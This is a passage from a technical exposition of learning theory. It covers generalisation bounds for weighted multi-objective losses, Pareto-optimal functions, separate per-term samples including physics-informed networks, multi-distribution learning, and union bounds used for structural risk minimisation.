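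Wegel and colleagues point out that this holds only for bounds that treat the whole class alike. The fast rates from local Rademacher complexity depend on a small neighbourhood of the best function, which is different for each weighting p. Their localised theorem therefore uses the union of all these neighbourhoods. The number of weightings does not matter if the neighbourhoods are much the same, but otherwise the bound grows with the set of weightings. For a finite set of M weightings, they also prove a version with a second union bound, which replaces log K with log(KM).

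### Covering the mixing weights

Earlier work paid for the choice of weights in a more expensive way. In 2020, Cortes, Gonzalvo and colleagues, in *Agnostic Learning with Multiple Objectives*, argued that a fixed set of mixing weights can badly harm some of the terms, and that people often can't express their preferences as numbers anyway. They proposed minimising the worst case,

max over p in P of L_p(f)

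where P is the set of mixing weights that might turn out to be the right ones. If P contains all mixing weights, the worst case puts the whole weight on the largest term, and this is the same as minimising the largest risk.

P is usually infinite, so Cortes and colleagues cover it at a single scale ε, as in the one-scale argument for function classes. A union bound makes the generalisation bound hold for every point in the cover at once, and replacing any p in P with its nearest point in the cover changes the weighted loss by at most bε.

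When P contains all mixing weights, the cover has about (1/ε)^(K−1) members. The logarithm of its size is (K − 1)·log(1/ε), so the confidence term is of order √(K/n), ignoring the factor that depends on ε. To keep the confidence term the same size, the sample would have to grow in proportion to the number of loss terms.

Súkeník and Lampert need no cover. For any one function f,

L_p(f) − L^_p(f) = p₁·[L₁(f) − L^₁(f)] + … + p_K·[L_K(f) − L^_K(f)]

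The right-hand side is a weighted average of K numbers, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Bounding it at the K corners of P, where all the weight is on one term, therefore also bounds it at the infinitely many points between them. The confidence term is then of order √(log K/n).

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the union bound over the cover gives 0.047 for ten loss terms, and the union bound over the corners gives 0.017. For a thousand terms, the cover gives 0.48 and the corners give 0.023. These figures omit a constant factor that both bounds share. The cover also adds bε to the bound.

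The cover can still give a tighter bound if P is very small. If a user will consider only three weightings of a thousand terms, a union bound over those three weighted losses contributes log 3 instead of log 1,000.

Cortes and colleagues tested their method by alternating two kinds of gradient step, one that changes the network to lower the weighted loss and one that changes the mixing weights to raise it. They compared the result with uniform weights on three datasets, using logistic regression and a neural network with layers of 1,024, 512 and 128 units. On Adult, a dataset of census records, the network's hinge loss on test data fell from 0.91 to 0.39, but its 1-norm loss rose from 0.15 to 0.85. (The area under the ROC curve, a measure of ranking quality that was not among the training losses, improved from 0.81 to 0.88.)

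The largest of the four reported test losses fell in four of the six combinations of dataset and model and rose in the other two. This is modest support for the method. The result on the Adult dataset also shows how much one loss term can worsen when another improves.

### A good total with a poor term

None of the bounds on a weighted sum imply that each term is near its own optimum. Suppose F contains three functions, whose risks under two terms are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). With equal mixing weights, the smallest total is 0.5, so ERM with unlimited data would return one of the first two functions. Its excess risk would be zero, but it would have the worst possible value on one of the terms. Minimising the larger of the two risks would select (0.6, 0.6), but no mixing weights would, because for any weights one of the other two functions has a total of at most 0.5.

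This gap closes when the class and the losses are both convex. An example is the class of networks with one hidden layer, unlimited width and bounded path norm, under the squared or logistic loss. Súkeník and Lampert note that varying the weights can then recover every sensible trade-off.

A small excess risk on the weighted sum limits the excess risk on each term if the terms are compatible, meaning that some function in F has excess risk at most η on every term. In that case, if a function has excess risk ε on the weighted sum, the weighted average of its excess risks on the K terms is at most ε + η. None of these excess risks is negative, so the one on term k is at most (ε + η)/p_k.

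For ten equally weighted terms, ε = 0.1 and η = 0, this limit is 1, which is vacuous. Bringing every term within 0.1 of its optimum this way would require ε = 0.01 and about 5.2 million examples. If all ten optima are zero, minimising the largest risk achieves the same with 55,000 examples.

A weakness of using the largest risk is that if noise keeps one term from falling below 0.4, the others can be as high as 0.4 without affecting the maximum. Wegel and colleagues therefore combine the excess risks, subtracting from each term the lowest risk any predictor could reach, but these lowest risks are generally unknown.

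### Pareto-optimal functions on the sample and in truth

A user may want to see all the reasonable trade-offs instead of choosing one scalarisation. One function dominates another if it is no worse on any term and better on at least one. A function is Pareto-optimal if no function in F dominates it. We can apply this definition to the true risks or to the empirical risks, but we can compute only the empirical version.

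Súkeník and Lampert asked how closely the two sets of functions match, and found an asymmetry. Every truly Pareto-optimal function g has a good stand-in among the empirically Pareto-optimal ones. With probability at least 1 − delta, for each such g there is an empirically Pareto-optimal f^ with

L_k(f^) ≤ L_k(g) + 2C_k for every k

For the proof, we take f^ = g if g is empirically Pareto-optimal. Otherwise, some empirically Pareto-optimal f^ dominates g on the sample, so L^_k(f^) ≤ L^_k(g) for every k. Replacing the empirical risks with true risks changes each side of this inequality by at most C_k.

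Much less is true in the opposite direction. If f^ is empirically Pareto-optimal, then for every other function h there is at least one k with L_k(f^) ≤ L_k(h) + 2C_k, because otherwise h would have a lower empirical loss than f^ on every term. But this k may depend on h, and f^ may be far worse than h on all the other terms.

The counterexample uses piecewise constant classifiers on the interval from 0 to 1, with at most J jumps between the two labels. The inputs are uniform and the labels are fair coin tosses. The two loss terms are the number of jumps and the error rate. Every classifier has a true error rate of one half, so only the two constant classifiers, which have no jumps, are truly Pareto-optimal.

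On a sample, however, each additional jump lets the classifier fit a few more of the random labels. With enough examples, the empirically Pareto-optimal set almost always includes a classifier for every number of jumps up to J. The one with J jumps has the lowest training error, so no other classifier dominates it on the sample. But its true error is no lower than that of a constant classifier, which has no jumps.

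Uniform convergence holds here, because the number of jumps has no generalisation gap and the gap in the error rate shrinks to zero as n grows. But a tiny gap in the error rate is enough to make a large sacrifice in the number of jumps look worthwhile.

The same thing can happen with a weighted sum. If we divide the number of jumps by J to bring it into [0, 1], give it a mixing weight of 0.05, and assume that the gap in the error rate is at most 0.05, the excess-risk bound limits the jump term to 2 · 0.95 · 0.05/0.05 = 1.9. The jump term is never more than 1, so this bound allows any number of jumps.

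Súkeník and Lampert state a condition, ray completeness, under which every empirically Pareto-optimal function is close to a truly optimal one on all terms. It requires that, for any positive proportions between the K risks, some Pareto-optimal function has its risks in exactly those proportions. They describe the condition as quite restrictive, since it fails if any risk cannot get arbitrarily close to zero.

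For general estimates the condition is not quite sufficient either. The published proof adds a constant to each term and assumes that the shifted risks are still ray complete, which does not follow. Suppose that the Pareto-optimal functions have risks (s, 1 − s) for all s between 0 and 1, and that another function q has risks (100, 0). If the estimate of the second term is slightly too high for every function except q, then q has the lowest estimate of that term and is empirically Pareto-optimal, although no truly optimal function has a first risk above 1. This particular failure cannot occur when the estimates are averages of non-negative losses, because a function with a risk of zero then also has an empirical risk of zero.

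The lasso, a standard method for linear regression, illustrates the asymmetry. It minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights, and a larger λ usually makes the solution use fewer inputs. Statisticians often compute the whole path of solutions as λ varies. The guarantee for truly Pareto-optimal functions implies that this path misses nothing important, in that no linear function is substantially better than a solution on the path on one term without being worse on the other.

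But a particular solution on the path may have much larger weights than it needs to reach its true accuracy. Súkeník and Lampert recommend checking the solutions on validation data if sparsity matters.

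## Loss terms with separate samples or separate distributions

Loss terms often have their own data. If two hospitals want to share a network, one may have a million scans and the other a thousand, from different scanners and patients. Suppose term k has its own n_k independent examples, possibly from its own distribution. Then L_k(f) is the risk under that distribution, L^_k(f) is the average loss on those examples, and R(H_k) is the complexity of the loss class on n_k examples.

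### The scarcest data can dominate

Splitting delta equally among the terms works as it did for a shared sample, because the union bound holds whether or not the samples overlap. With probability at least 1 − delta, every f in F and every k satisfy

L_k(f) ≤ L^_k(f) + 2R(H_k) + b · √( log(K/delta) / (2n_k) )

If R(H_k) is at most A_k/√n_k, the gap of term k is at most c_k/√n_k, where c_k = 2A_k + b·√(log(K/delta)/2). The gap of a weighted sum with mixing weights p_k is then at most

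p₁c₁/√n₁ + … + p_K·c_K/√n_K

If the two hospitals have equal mixing weights, and A = 10, b = 1 and delta = 0.05, then c is about 21.4 for both. The bound on the gap is 0.02 for the hospital with a million scans, 0.68 for the one with a thousand, and 0.35 for the weighted sum. Unlimited data from the larger hospital would lower the bound on the sum only to 0.34, whereas another thousand scans from the smaller one would lower it to 0.25.

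If we can still choose where to collect a total of N examples, the bound is smallest when one more example would help every term equally, that is, when p_k·c_k/n_k^(3/2) is the same for all k. The sample sizes should therefore be proportional to (p_k·c_k)^(2/3), and the bound becomes

[ (p₁c₁)^(2/3) + … + (p_K·c_K)^(2/3) ]^(3/2) / √N

For two equally complex terms with mixing weights 0.9 and 0.1, the best split of the examples is 81% to 19%. An even split needs 32% more examples for the same bound. If the aim is instead to keep the largest gap small, n_k should be proportional to c_k², regardless of the mixing weights.

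### Applying McDiarmid's inequality once

The union bound allows for all K samples being misleading in the same direction. Independent samples rarely are, so a tighter bound is possible if the mixing weights are fixed in advance. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, study a central model that learns from many separate devices or organisations. They apply McDiarmid's inequality once, to the largest value over F of the whole weighted sum of gaps.

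Changing one example of term k changes this quantity by at most p_k·b/n_k. There are n_k such examples, so the squares add up to b²·Σp_k²/n_k. With probability at least 1 − delta, every f in F satisfies

L_p(f) ≤ L^_p(f) + 2R_p + b · √( (log(1/delta)/2) · (p₁²/n₁ + … + p_K²/n_K) )

Here R_p is the weighted Rademacher complexity, in which each example of term k has weight p_k/n_k instead of 1/n. It is at most the weighted average of the R(H_k).

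The union bound's confidence term contains the sum p₁/√n₁ + … + p_K/√n_K. This bound's confidence term instead contains the square root of the sum of the squares of the same numbers, which is never larger, and it has no log K. For K equally weighted loss terms with n examples each, the sum of squares is 1/(Kn), so the confidence term is the same as for one loss term with all Kn examples. The table divides 10,000 examples equally among the loss terms, with b = 1 and delta = 0.05.

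| Terms | Examples per term | Confidence term, union bound | Confidence term, McDiarmid once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.19 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.012 |

The complexity term can improve just as much. Suppose every loss is a 1-Lipschitz function of the output of one shared network with bounded path norm. The contraction rule allows a different function for each example, so the earlier calculation gives R_p ≤ 2BX·√(Σp_k²/n_k). For 100 terms with 100 examples each and 2BX = 10, the right-hand side is 0.1. Bounding each term separately gives 1, which makes the final bound vacuous.

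The gain is small when one small sample dominates the sum. For the two hospitals, the confidence term falls only from 0.022 to 0.019. As with a shared sample, the result covers only the weighted total, so a guarantee for each hospital still needs the union bound.

Mohri and colleagues rewrite the sum of squares as s/n, where n is the total number of examples and s is the skewness. The skewness is 1 when the mixing weights match each group's share of the data and larger otherwise. If 90% of 10,000 examples come from one group but both groups have weight 1/2, s is 2.8, and s/n is the same as for about 3,600 examples with matching shares. If the smaller group has all the weight, s is 10 and the equivalent number is 1,000.

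This also changes the best way to divide a fixed number of samples among the terms. When the terms share one class and R_p shrinks with the sum of squares, n_k should be proportional to p_k, which makes s equal to 1. Making n_k proportional to p_k^(2/3) is best only if we bound the complexities separately.

If the mixing weights are unrestricted, the worst case puts all the weight on the term with the fewest examples, and s becomes n divided by the smallest n_k. If the clients were thousands of phones with a few examples each, the bound would be useless, so Mohri and colleagues suggest grouping similar clients into larger domains.

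### Physics-informed neural networks

A physics-informed neural network approximates the solution of a differential equation, and its training loss measures how badly it violates the equation and the conditions that go with it. The Poisson equation, for example, asks for a function u with −Δu = q inside a region and u = 0 on its boundary. The function q is known, and the Laplacian Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u in each coordinate. A network f then has two loss terms:

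L^₁(f) = average of (Δf(x) + q(x))² over n₁ random points inside the region

L^₂(f) = average of f(y)² over n₂ random points on the boundary

Training minimises L^₁ + λ·L^₂ for some chosen λ. The two loss terms use separate samples of points from different distributions. The points need no labels, and a computer can generate as many as computing time allows.

The contraction rule deals with L₂, because f(y)² depends only on the network's output at y. It can't do the same for L₁, because Δf(x) is not a function of f(x). Hong, Siegel and Xu (2021), in *A Priori Analysis of Stable Neural Network Solutions to Numerical PDEs*, show how little the size of a network's output reveals about its derivatives. Their example has three hidden units and weights of fixed size:

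f(x) = ReLU(x + ε) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − ε)

This is a triangular spike of height ε and width 2ε, with slopes of 1 and −1. On the interval from −1 to 1, its root-mean-square slope is √3/ε times its root-mean-square value. This ratio is about 173 at ε = 0.01 and grows without bound as ε shrinks.

We therefore need the complexity of the class of Laplacians. The second derivative of ReLU is zero wherever it exists, so people use smoother activations, such as tanh or the cube of ReLU. With the cube, a network with one hidden layer has the Laplacian

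Δf(x) = 6·[ v₁|w₁|²·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + v_m|w_m|²·ReLU(w_m·x) ]

The Laplacian Δf is an ordinary ReLU network with output weights 6|w_j|²v_j. If the sum of the |v_j||w_j|³ is at most B, the bound for one hidden layer gives a complexity of at most 12BX/√n₁ for the Laplacians. The outputs of f have complexity at most 6BX³/√n₂, since the slope of t³ is at most 3X² for |t| ≤ X. The squared error then multiplies each bound by the Lipschitz constant for that loss term, which for L₁ depends on how large Δf + q can be.

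The weights matter more in the interior term for other activations too. Multiplying all input weights by 10 turns f(x) into f(10x), whose Laplacian is 100 times as large at corresponding points.

*Optimization and generalization analysis for two-layer physics-informed neural networks without over-parametrization* (Zeng and Gu, 2025) avoids the second loss term when solving the Poisson equation on the unit ball. It multiplies the network by |x|² − 1, which is zero on the boundary, so every function in the class satisfies the boundary condition exactly and only interior points are necessary. However, the product rule gives a Laplacian with three sums instead of one, and one of them has a factor of 2d, where d is the number of coordinates. The method also requires a simple formula that vanishes on the boundary, which an irregular region may not have.

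### Two bounds with separate samples

Nießen and Müller's analysis of projected gradient descent keeps both samples. In addition to the bound on the training loss, Nießen and Müller prove that the gap between training loss and risk, at the step with the lowest training loss, is at most

C₄/√m + C₅ · √( log(1/delta) / min(n₁, n₂) )

The rate depends on the smaller of the two sample sizes, so with only ten boundary points, even a million interior points do little to tighten the bound. Taking the minimum is a simplification because the boundary term is multiplied by λ. If λ is small, a small boundary sample loosens the bound less than this formula implies.

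The term C₄/√m depends on the width m and doesn't shrink with more data. It comes from comparing the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights. For inputs of length at most 1, the complexity of the network class is at most

p²·β/(2√m) + κ·p/√n

where p/√m is the distance each hidden weight vector may move, κ is the largest slope of the activation, and β is the largest second derivative. In their experiment p was 40, m was at most 30 and the activation was tanh. The first part alone is then about 112, so the bound is vacuous at that scale.

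The published bound also needs a correction if training draws new points at every step. Choosing the step with the lowest training loss then also means choosing one of T batches, and the lowest loss may come from an unrepresentative batch. A union bound over the batches corrects for this by replacing log(1/delta) with log(T/delta), up to constants.

A small loss is useful only if it implies a small error in the solution. For the Poisson equation, the distance between f and the true solution, in a suitable norm, is at most a constant times the square root of the risk. The part of this error due to the batch size therefore shrinks only like 1/min(n₁, n₂)^(1/4).

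Andre-Sloan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Networks for the Incompressible Navier-Stokes Equations*, treat the equations of fluid flow, which are nonlinear. Their network has one hidden layer with fixed output weights and predicts velocity and pressure. One loss term measures violations of the flow equations at N_r random points in space and time, and the other compares the initial velocity with the required one at N₀ points. The expected largest deviation is at most

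C_r/√N_r + C₀/√N₀

This bound has no delta. It also needs no union bound, because the largest value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest values, and expectations add. If the losses are bounded, one application of McDiarmid's inequality turns it into a high-probability bound.

The constant C_r grows linearly with the fluid's viscosity, which multiplies the second derivatives in the equations. The product of the velocity with its own derivatives is the hardest part to bound, because both factors depend on the same weights. Andre-Sloan and colleagues prove a separate contraction rule for this product. If one factor uses an activation with values up to b₁ and slope up to G₁, and the other uses one with values up to b₂ and slope up to G₂, then up to a constant factor the rule replaces the usual Lipschitz constant with b₁G₂ + b₂G₁, which mirrors the product rule for derivatives.

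The published constants are wrong because they add up the output weights of the different velocity components before taking absolute values. If a two-dimensional flow has components with opposite output weights, the weights cancel, and C_r can be zero even though the loss still varies across the class. Taking absolute values first fixes this, because the complexities of the components add up.

Andre-Sloan and colleagues suggest choosing N_r/N₀ of order (C_r/C₀)², which makes the two parts of the bound equal. For a fixed total number of points, the earlier budget rule gives (C_r/C₀)^(2/3) instead. If C_r is ten times C₀, the budget rule uses 4.6 interior points for each initial point instead of 100, and gives the same bound with fewer than half as many points in total.

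### One model for K distributions

Suppose that K groups of people share one model and one loss function, and that we want a small risk for the worst-off group. Pooling the data doesn't guarantee this. In an example by Mohri and colleagues, all inputs are identical, and the label is always 1 in one group and a fair coin toss in the other. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both groups predicts label 1 with probability 3/4. Its logarithmic loss on the second group is then 0.84, however large the sample. Predicting 1/2 would give a loss of 0.69 on both groups.

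Minimising the largest empirical risk works, at a price. For classifiers with VC dimension v, a uniform bound with accuracy ε takes of order v/ε² examples from each group, hence K·v/ε² in total. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, reduce this to

(v + K)/ε²

up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best known lower bound. For K = 100, v = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is 110,000 instead of 10 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The saving comes from adaptive sampling, which means deciding during training which group to sample next.

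The algorithm resembles a repeated game. It keeps a mixing weight p_k for each group and repeats three steps:

- It tops up the samples until group k has at least p_k·M examples, for a fixed number M, and runs ERM on the weighted loss.
- It estimates the risk of the resulting classifier on every group from a few fresh examples.
- It raises the mixing weights of the groups on which that classifier does badly.

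If n_k ≥ p_k·M, the sum of the p_k²/n_k is at most 1/M, so the weighted data are as good as M examples from a single distribution. The mixing weights depend on the data, so the bound must hold for all of them at once. Covering them adds roughly K to the complexity v, so M is of order (v + K)/ε². Zhang and colleagues show, as their main technical step, that reusing examples between rounds keeps the total within logarithmic factors of M. Testing one classifier at a time involves no complexity term and takes only about K/ε² examples over all rounds.

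The result extends beyond VC classes. If a network class has Rademacher complexity at most A/√n on any n examples, the number of samples required is of order (A² + K)/ε². Measuring several losses on every group increases this number only by factors logarithmic in the number of losses.

Peng's *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) reached almost the same rate at the same time, with an extra factor that grows more slowly than any power of K/ε. Peng's algorithm may take exponential time even if each ERM problem is easy, whereas Zhang and colleagues' algorithm searches the class using only ERM.

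The guarantee applies to a randomised classifier, which makes each prediction with a classifier picked at random from all rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any method that returns a single member of the class needs of order K·v/ε² examples on some problem, and so loses the advantage in sample size.

The constants are also very large. In the version for several losses, M is at least 400 million times (v + K)/ε². Adaptive sampling can save at most a factor of K or v, whichever is smaller, so the proved guarantee beats separate uniform bounds only when K and v are both on the order of a hundred million. With ε = 0.1 and 100 groups, the final classifier would be a random choice among about 20 million classifiers.

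Adaptive sampling also requires collecting data in several rounds. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) notes that the known algorithms with the optimal rate need a number of rounds that grows at least polynomially in 1/ε. If some classifier is perfect on all groups, about log K rounds are enough, and the number of samples needed falls to (v + K)/ε, compared with K·v/ε without adaptive sampling.

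Bounded label noise is an intermediate case between perfect classifiers and arbitrary noise, in which the more likely label always leads by a clear margin. For a single distribution, this allows the fast rate v/ε. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, show that the fast rate doesn't carry over to joint learning, which needs at least order K/ε² samples unless we learn each distribution separately. The extra samples are needed to confirm, from noisy labels, that a classifier is close to the best one for a given distribution. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, separate learning needs about 100·K·v samples and joint learning at least 10,000·K, so sharing samples can help only if v is above about 100.

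### When unlabelled data can pay for the shared class

Wegel and colleagues consider K tasks, each with n_k labelled examples and N_k further inputs without labels. For each task, a small class with VC dimension u contains the best possible predictor, but a good compromise between the tasks may exist only in a larger shared class F, with VC dimension v. Because labels are often the expensive part of the data, we would like only the required number of unlabelled inputs to grow with v.

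This is impossible with the zero-one loss. Wegel and colleagues prove that finding a good classifier for every weighted sum of the risks requires on the order of K·v/ε² labelled examples, even if the learner already knows the best classifier for each task and the exact distribution of the inputs. Adaptive sampling doesn't help, because the weighted sums include each task's risk alone.

Knowing the best prediction for each of two biased coins isn't enough to determine the best single prediction for both. Suppose the first coin lands heads 90% of the time and the second 40%. The best separate predictions are heads for the first and tails for the second, and the best single prediction is heads, with an average error of 35%. If the probabilities of heads are instead 60% and 10%, the best separate predictions are the same, but the best single prediction is tails.

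With the squared loss, the best predictions are the probabilities, and the best compromise is their average. If h_k is the best predictor for task k, the excess risk of f over h_k is the mean of (f(x) − h_k(x))², as in the least-squares example. This mean depends on the inputs and on h_k but not on the labels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the logistic loss and other Bregman losses have a similar property, but the hinge loss and the absolute error do not.

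The algorithm therefore first uses the small classes to learn an approximation to each h_k from the labelled examples. It then labels the remaining inputs with these approximations and fits a function from the shared class F to them. The unlabelled inputs show how often each input occurs in each task, and so which task should have more influence at that input. If F contains every function, the best compromise at x is an average of the h_k(x), weighted by p_k times the density of x under task k.

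Let R(F) be the complexity of the shared class on N_k unlabelled inputs, and R(F_k) that of the small class on n_k labelled examples. A union bound over the tasks and both kinds of sample gives, up to constants, an error on task k of

R(F) + √(log(K/delta)/N_k) + √( R(F_k) + √(log(K/delta)/n_k) )

The larger class appears only in the term with N_k. The outer square root arises because a first-stage predictor with excess risk η can be at a distance of order √η from h_k. The method therefore needs on the order of K·u/ε⁴ labelled examples and K·v/ε² unlabelled inputs.

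For u = 10, v = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the method needs 100,000 labels per task and ordinary supervised training needs a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. At ε = 0.01, the method needs a billion and supervised training needs 100 million, so supervised training has the better guarantee. Wegel and colleagues use local Rademacher complexity to remove the extra square root when F is convex, the scalarisation is a weighted sum, and the losses are smooth and strongly convex. The method then needs on the order of u/ε labels and v/ε unlabelled inputs per task, or about 1,000 labels and a million unlabelled inputs at ε = 0.01.

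## Union bounds over function classes chosen after training

The theorems so far require a norm limit fixed before training, but we learn the network's final norm only afterwards. Taking a union bound over many possible limits solves this problem and loosens the guarantee only slightly.

### Why we can't insert the measured norm

Consider networks with one hidden layer, inputs of length at most 1 and a 1-Lipschitz loss in [0, 1]. If the path norm is at most B, the complexity is at most 2B/√n. So with probability at least 1 − delta, every network within the limit satisfies

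L(f) ≤ L^(f) + 4B/√n + √( log(1/delta) / (2n) )

If training returns a network with path norm 4.3, the theorem does not justify setting B = 4.3, because a different sample would have led to a different norm. At delta = 0.05, the theorem allows the bound to fail on 5% of samples for each B, and these samples can differ between values of B. In the worst case, the sets of samples on which the bound fails for twenty values of B do not overlap, and together they include every possible sample. If training then always returned a network whose norm is a value of B for which the bound fails on that sample, the bound would fail every time, even though the theorem is correct for each B.

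We could instead fix a generous limit on the norm before training, such as 1,000. The bound is then valid, but its complexity term is 4,000/√n even for a network of norm 4.3.

### Nested classes with shares of delta

Let F_k be the class of networks with path norm at most k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Apply the theorem to F_k with failure probability delta/(k(k+1)). Since 1/(k(k+1)) = 1/k − 1/(k+1), neighbouring terms cancel when we add the shares, and the total is exactly delta. The union bound also holds for an infinite sequence of events, so with probability at least 1 − delta, every k and every f in F_k satisfy

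L(f) ≤ L^(f) + 4k/√n + √( log(k(k+1)/delta) / (2n) )

Every network belongs to one of these classes, so we can measure the norm after training, round it up to a whole number k, and use the bound for that k.

For a norm of 5 and delta = 0.05, the complexity term is 20/√n and the confidence term is 1.79/√n, compared with 1.22/√n if we had fixed the norm limit in advance. For a norm of 500, the complexity term is 2,000/√n and the confidence term is 2.78/√n. The hundredfold increase in the norm multiplies the complexity term by 100 but adds only about 1/√n to the confidence term. At a norm of 500, it takes about 4 million examples to bring the bound below 1, and the union bound adds very little to that number.

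Lei and Xie use the same shares for the path norm and two Frobenius norms, all measured after training. They assign the class with limits r₁, r₂ and r₃ a share of delta divided by r₁(r₁+1)·r₂(r₂+1)·r₃(r₃+1). The sum over all three limits is a product of three sums that each equal 1, so the shares again add up to delta. Even if all three limits are 500, the one-sided confidence term is only 4.5/√n.

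We can also divide delta among the classes using any non-negative weights w_k that sum to at most 1, and the confidence term for class k then contains log(1/(w_k·delta)). The University of British Columbia lecture *Structural Risk Minimization* (2022) uses w_k = 6/(π²k²). If we expect a norm near 500, we can give half of delta to the class with norm limit 500, as long as we decide this before training. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* calls such a weighting "a weak form of committing to a hypothesis".

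In the extreme case, each class contains a single function and has complexity zero. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives each function a binary code, such that no code is the beginning of another, and a share of delta equal to delta/2^(length of the code). By Kraft's inequality, these shares add up to at most delta. With 10,000 examples, a network that such a code describes in 1,000 bits has a gap of at most 0.19, no matter how many weights it has. The bound holds for a network chosen by training, as long as the code was fixed beforehand.

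### Integer steps and doubling steps

The limits need not be whole numbers. The table gives √n times the bound on the generalisation gap for several sequences of limits. In each sequence, the j-th limit is assigned a failure probability of delta/(j(j+1)), with delta = 0.05.

| Limits on the path norm | Norm 5 | Norm 5.1 | Norm 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact norm, fixed in advance | 21.2 | 21.6 | 2,001 |
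| 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 21.8 | 25.8 | 2,003 |
| 1, 1.01, 1.01², … | 22.6 | 23.0 | 2,012 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 33.7 | 33.7 | 2,050 |

If the limits double instead of increasing by 1, only ten are needed to reach 500, which lowers the confidence term from 2.78/√n to 1.96/√n. But rounding a norm up to the next limit can then nearly double the complexity term, which is much larger than the confidence term. For example, a norm of 513 is rounded up to 1,024. Whole-number limits are usually better for norms above 1.

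Rounding small norms up to whole numbers can make the bound much looser. If we multiply all inputs by 1,000 and divide the input weights by 1,000, the network's outputs stay the same, but a path norm of 5 becomes 0.005. Rounding that up to 1 makes the complexity term 200 times larger. Rounding up to the next power of 2 (…, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4, …) at most doubles the term at any scale, and using steps of 1% increases it by at most 1%.

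### Margins chosen after training

The margin γ raises the same problem. Bartlett and Mendelson state their margin bound for a margin loss chosen in advance, but we would like to choose γ after seeing the trained network's margins. A larger γ shrinks the complexity term, which is proportional to 1/γ, but raises the average margin loss on the sample.

Koltchinskii and Panchenko apply a union bound to the margins 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with the k-th failure probability proportional to 1/k². Any other γ up to 1 is rounded down to the next margin in the sequence. Rounding down cannot raise the margin loss, and it at most doubles 1/γ. The resulting bound holds for all γ between 0 and 1 at once, so we can try them all and report the smallest value. Compared with a margin fixed in advance, the complexity term doubles and the bound gains an extra term of

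√( log log₂(2/γ) / n )

For γ = 0.001 and 10,000 examples, the extra term is only 0.015. Koltchinskii and Panchenko note that a finer sequence can replace the factor of 2 with any factor above 1.

For ReLU networks with a path-norm bound, we don't need a separate union bound over margins. Dividing the output weights of a network f by γ divides its path norm by γ without changing any predicted label. The margin loss of f at margin γ equals that of f/γ at margin 1. The bound for nested classes holds for every network, including f/γ. A network of norm 500 that separates its training examples with a margin of 100 therefore has the same bound as one of norm 5 with a margin of 1. With 10,000 examples, its true error rate is at most about 22%.

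### Structural risk minimisation

So far the bound has only assessed a network that training has already returned. We can also use it to choose one. Structural risk minimisation (SRM), which *Understanding Machine Learning* credits to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974, picks the class and the function together by minimising

L^(f) + pen(k), with pen(k) = 2R(H_k) + b · √( log(2k(k+1)/delta) / (2n) )

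over all k and all f in F_k, where H_k is the loss class of F_k. If we can run ERM on each class, the procedure is simple: find the empirical minimiser in F₁, F₂ and so on, add the penalty to each training loss, and keep the smallest total. UBC's version stops once the penalties of all remaining classes exceed the best total so far, because a training loss can't be negative. With 10,000 examples and the path-norm classes, this happens at k = 25 or earlier. With only one class, SRM is the same as ERM.

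Let f^ now be the function that SRM returns, from class k^, and let g_k be the best function in F_k. For every k,

L(f^) ≤ L^(f^) + pen(k^) ≤ L^(g_k) + pen(k) ≤ L(g_k) + pen(k) + b · √( log(2k(k+1)/delta) / (2n) )

The first inequality is the uniform bound. The second holds because g_k was one of the candidates, and SRM chose the smallest total. The third is Hoeffding's inequality for g_k. Each class uses a failure probability of delta/(2k(k+1)) twice, once for its uniform bound and once for Hoeffding's inequality, so the total is delta. With probability at least 1 − delta,

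L(f^) ≤ min over k of [ L(g_k) + 2R(H_k) + b · √( 2·log(2k(k+1)/delta) / n ) ]

For each k, the expression in brackets is the earlier bound for ERM on F_k, with log(2k(k+1)/delta) in place of log(2/delta). SRM therefore has nearly as good a guarantee as ERM on the class with the best bound, even if we don't know in advance which class that is. If F₅ is the best class, guaranteeing an excess risk of at most 0.1 over g₅ takes about 56,500 examples, compared with 51,600 if we had chosen F₅ in advance.

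SRM can also be used to select the best limit K in the invented example, where the approximation error is 1/K and the complexity is K/√n. With n = 10,000 and the confidence term included, the bound is 0.310 if we know in advance that K = 7 is best and 0.322 if SRM is used to select it.

*Understanding Machine Learning* points out that we don't know in advance how many examples SRM needs, because the number depends on which class contains a good function. A more serious problem is that SRM compares upper bounds on the risk. With 10,000 examples, F₅ has to lower the training loss by slightly more than 0.16 before SRM selects it over F₁. If the true gap grows much more slowly with the norm than the bound does, SRM will select too small a class. Bartlett and Mendelson cite theoretical and experimental evidence that no penalty that ignores the training data works well for all problems. This is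 one reason to use the empirical complexity R^(H_k) in the penalty, even though it requires a larger confidence term.

For the path-norm classes, SRM is close to ordinary regularisation. Apart from rounding and the logarithm, it minimises the training loss plus 4/√n times the path norm. Koltchinskii and Panchenko prove similar guarantees for neural networks trained with penalties computed from the weights.

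### The complexity of a union of classes

The union bounds above divide delta among classes. We can also use a union bound inside the calculation of Rademacher complexity, where there is no delta. Suppose that F₁, …, F_m are classes of functions whose values on the sample lie between −c and c. *Resolution-Consistent Greedy Neural Approximation on Infinite-Dimensional Spaces* (2026) gives the rule in a simple form:

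R^(F₁ ∪ … ∪ F_m) ≤ max over j of R^(F_j) + c · √( 2·log m / n )

If each class contains one function, every R^(F_j) is zero and the rule reduces to Massart's lemma. For a thousand classes with c = 1 and n = 10,000, the added term is 0.037.

Lei and Xie prove a version in which c is the largest root-mean-square value on the sample instead of the largest absolute value. Let S_j be the largest signed average over F_j for one draw of the random signs, so that R^(F_j) is the mean of S_j. The proof starts from a concentration inequality for each class separately:

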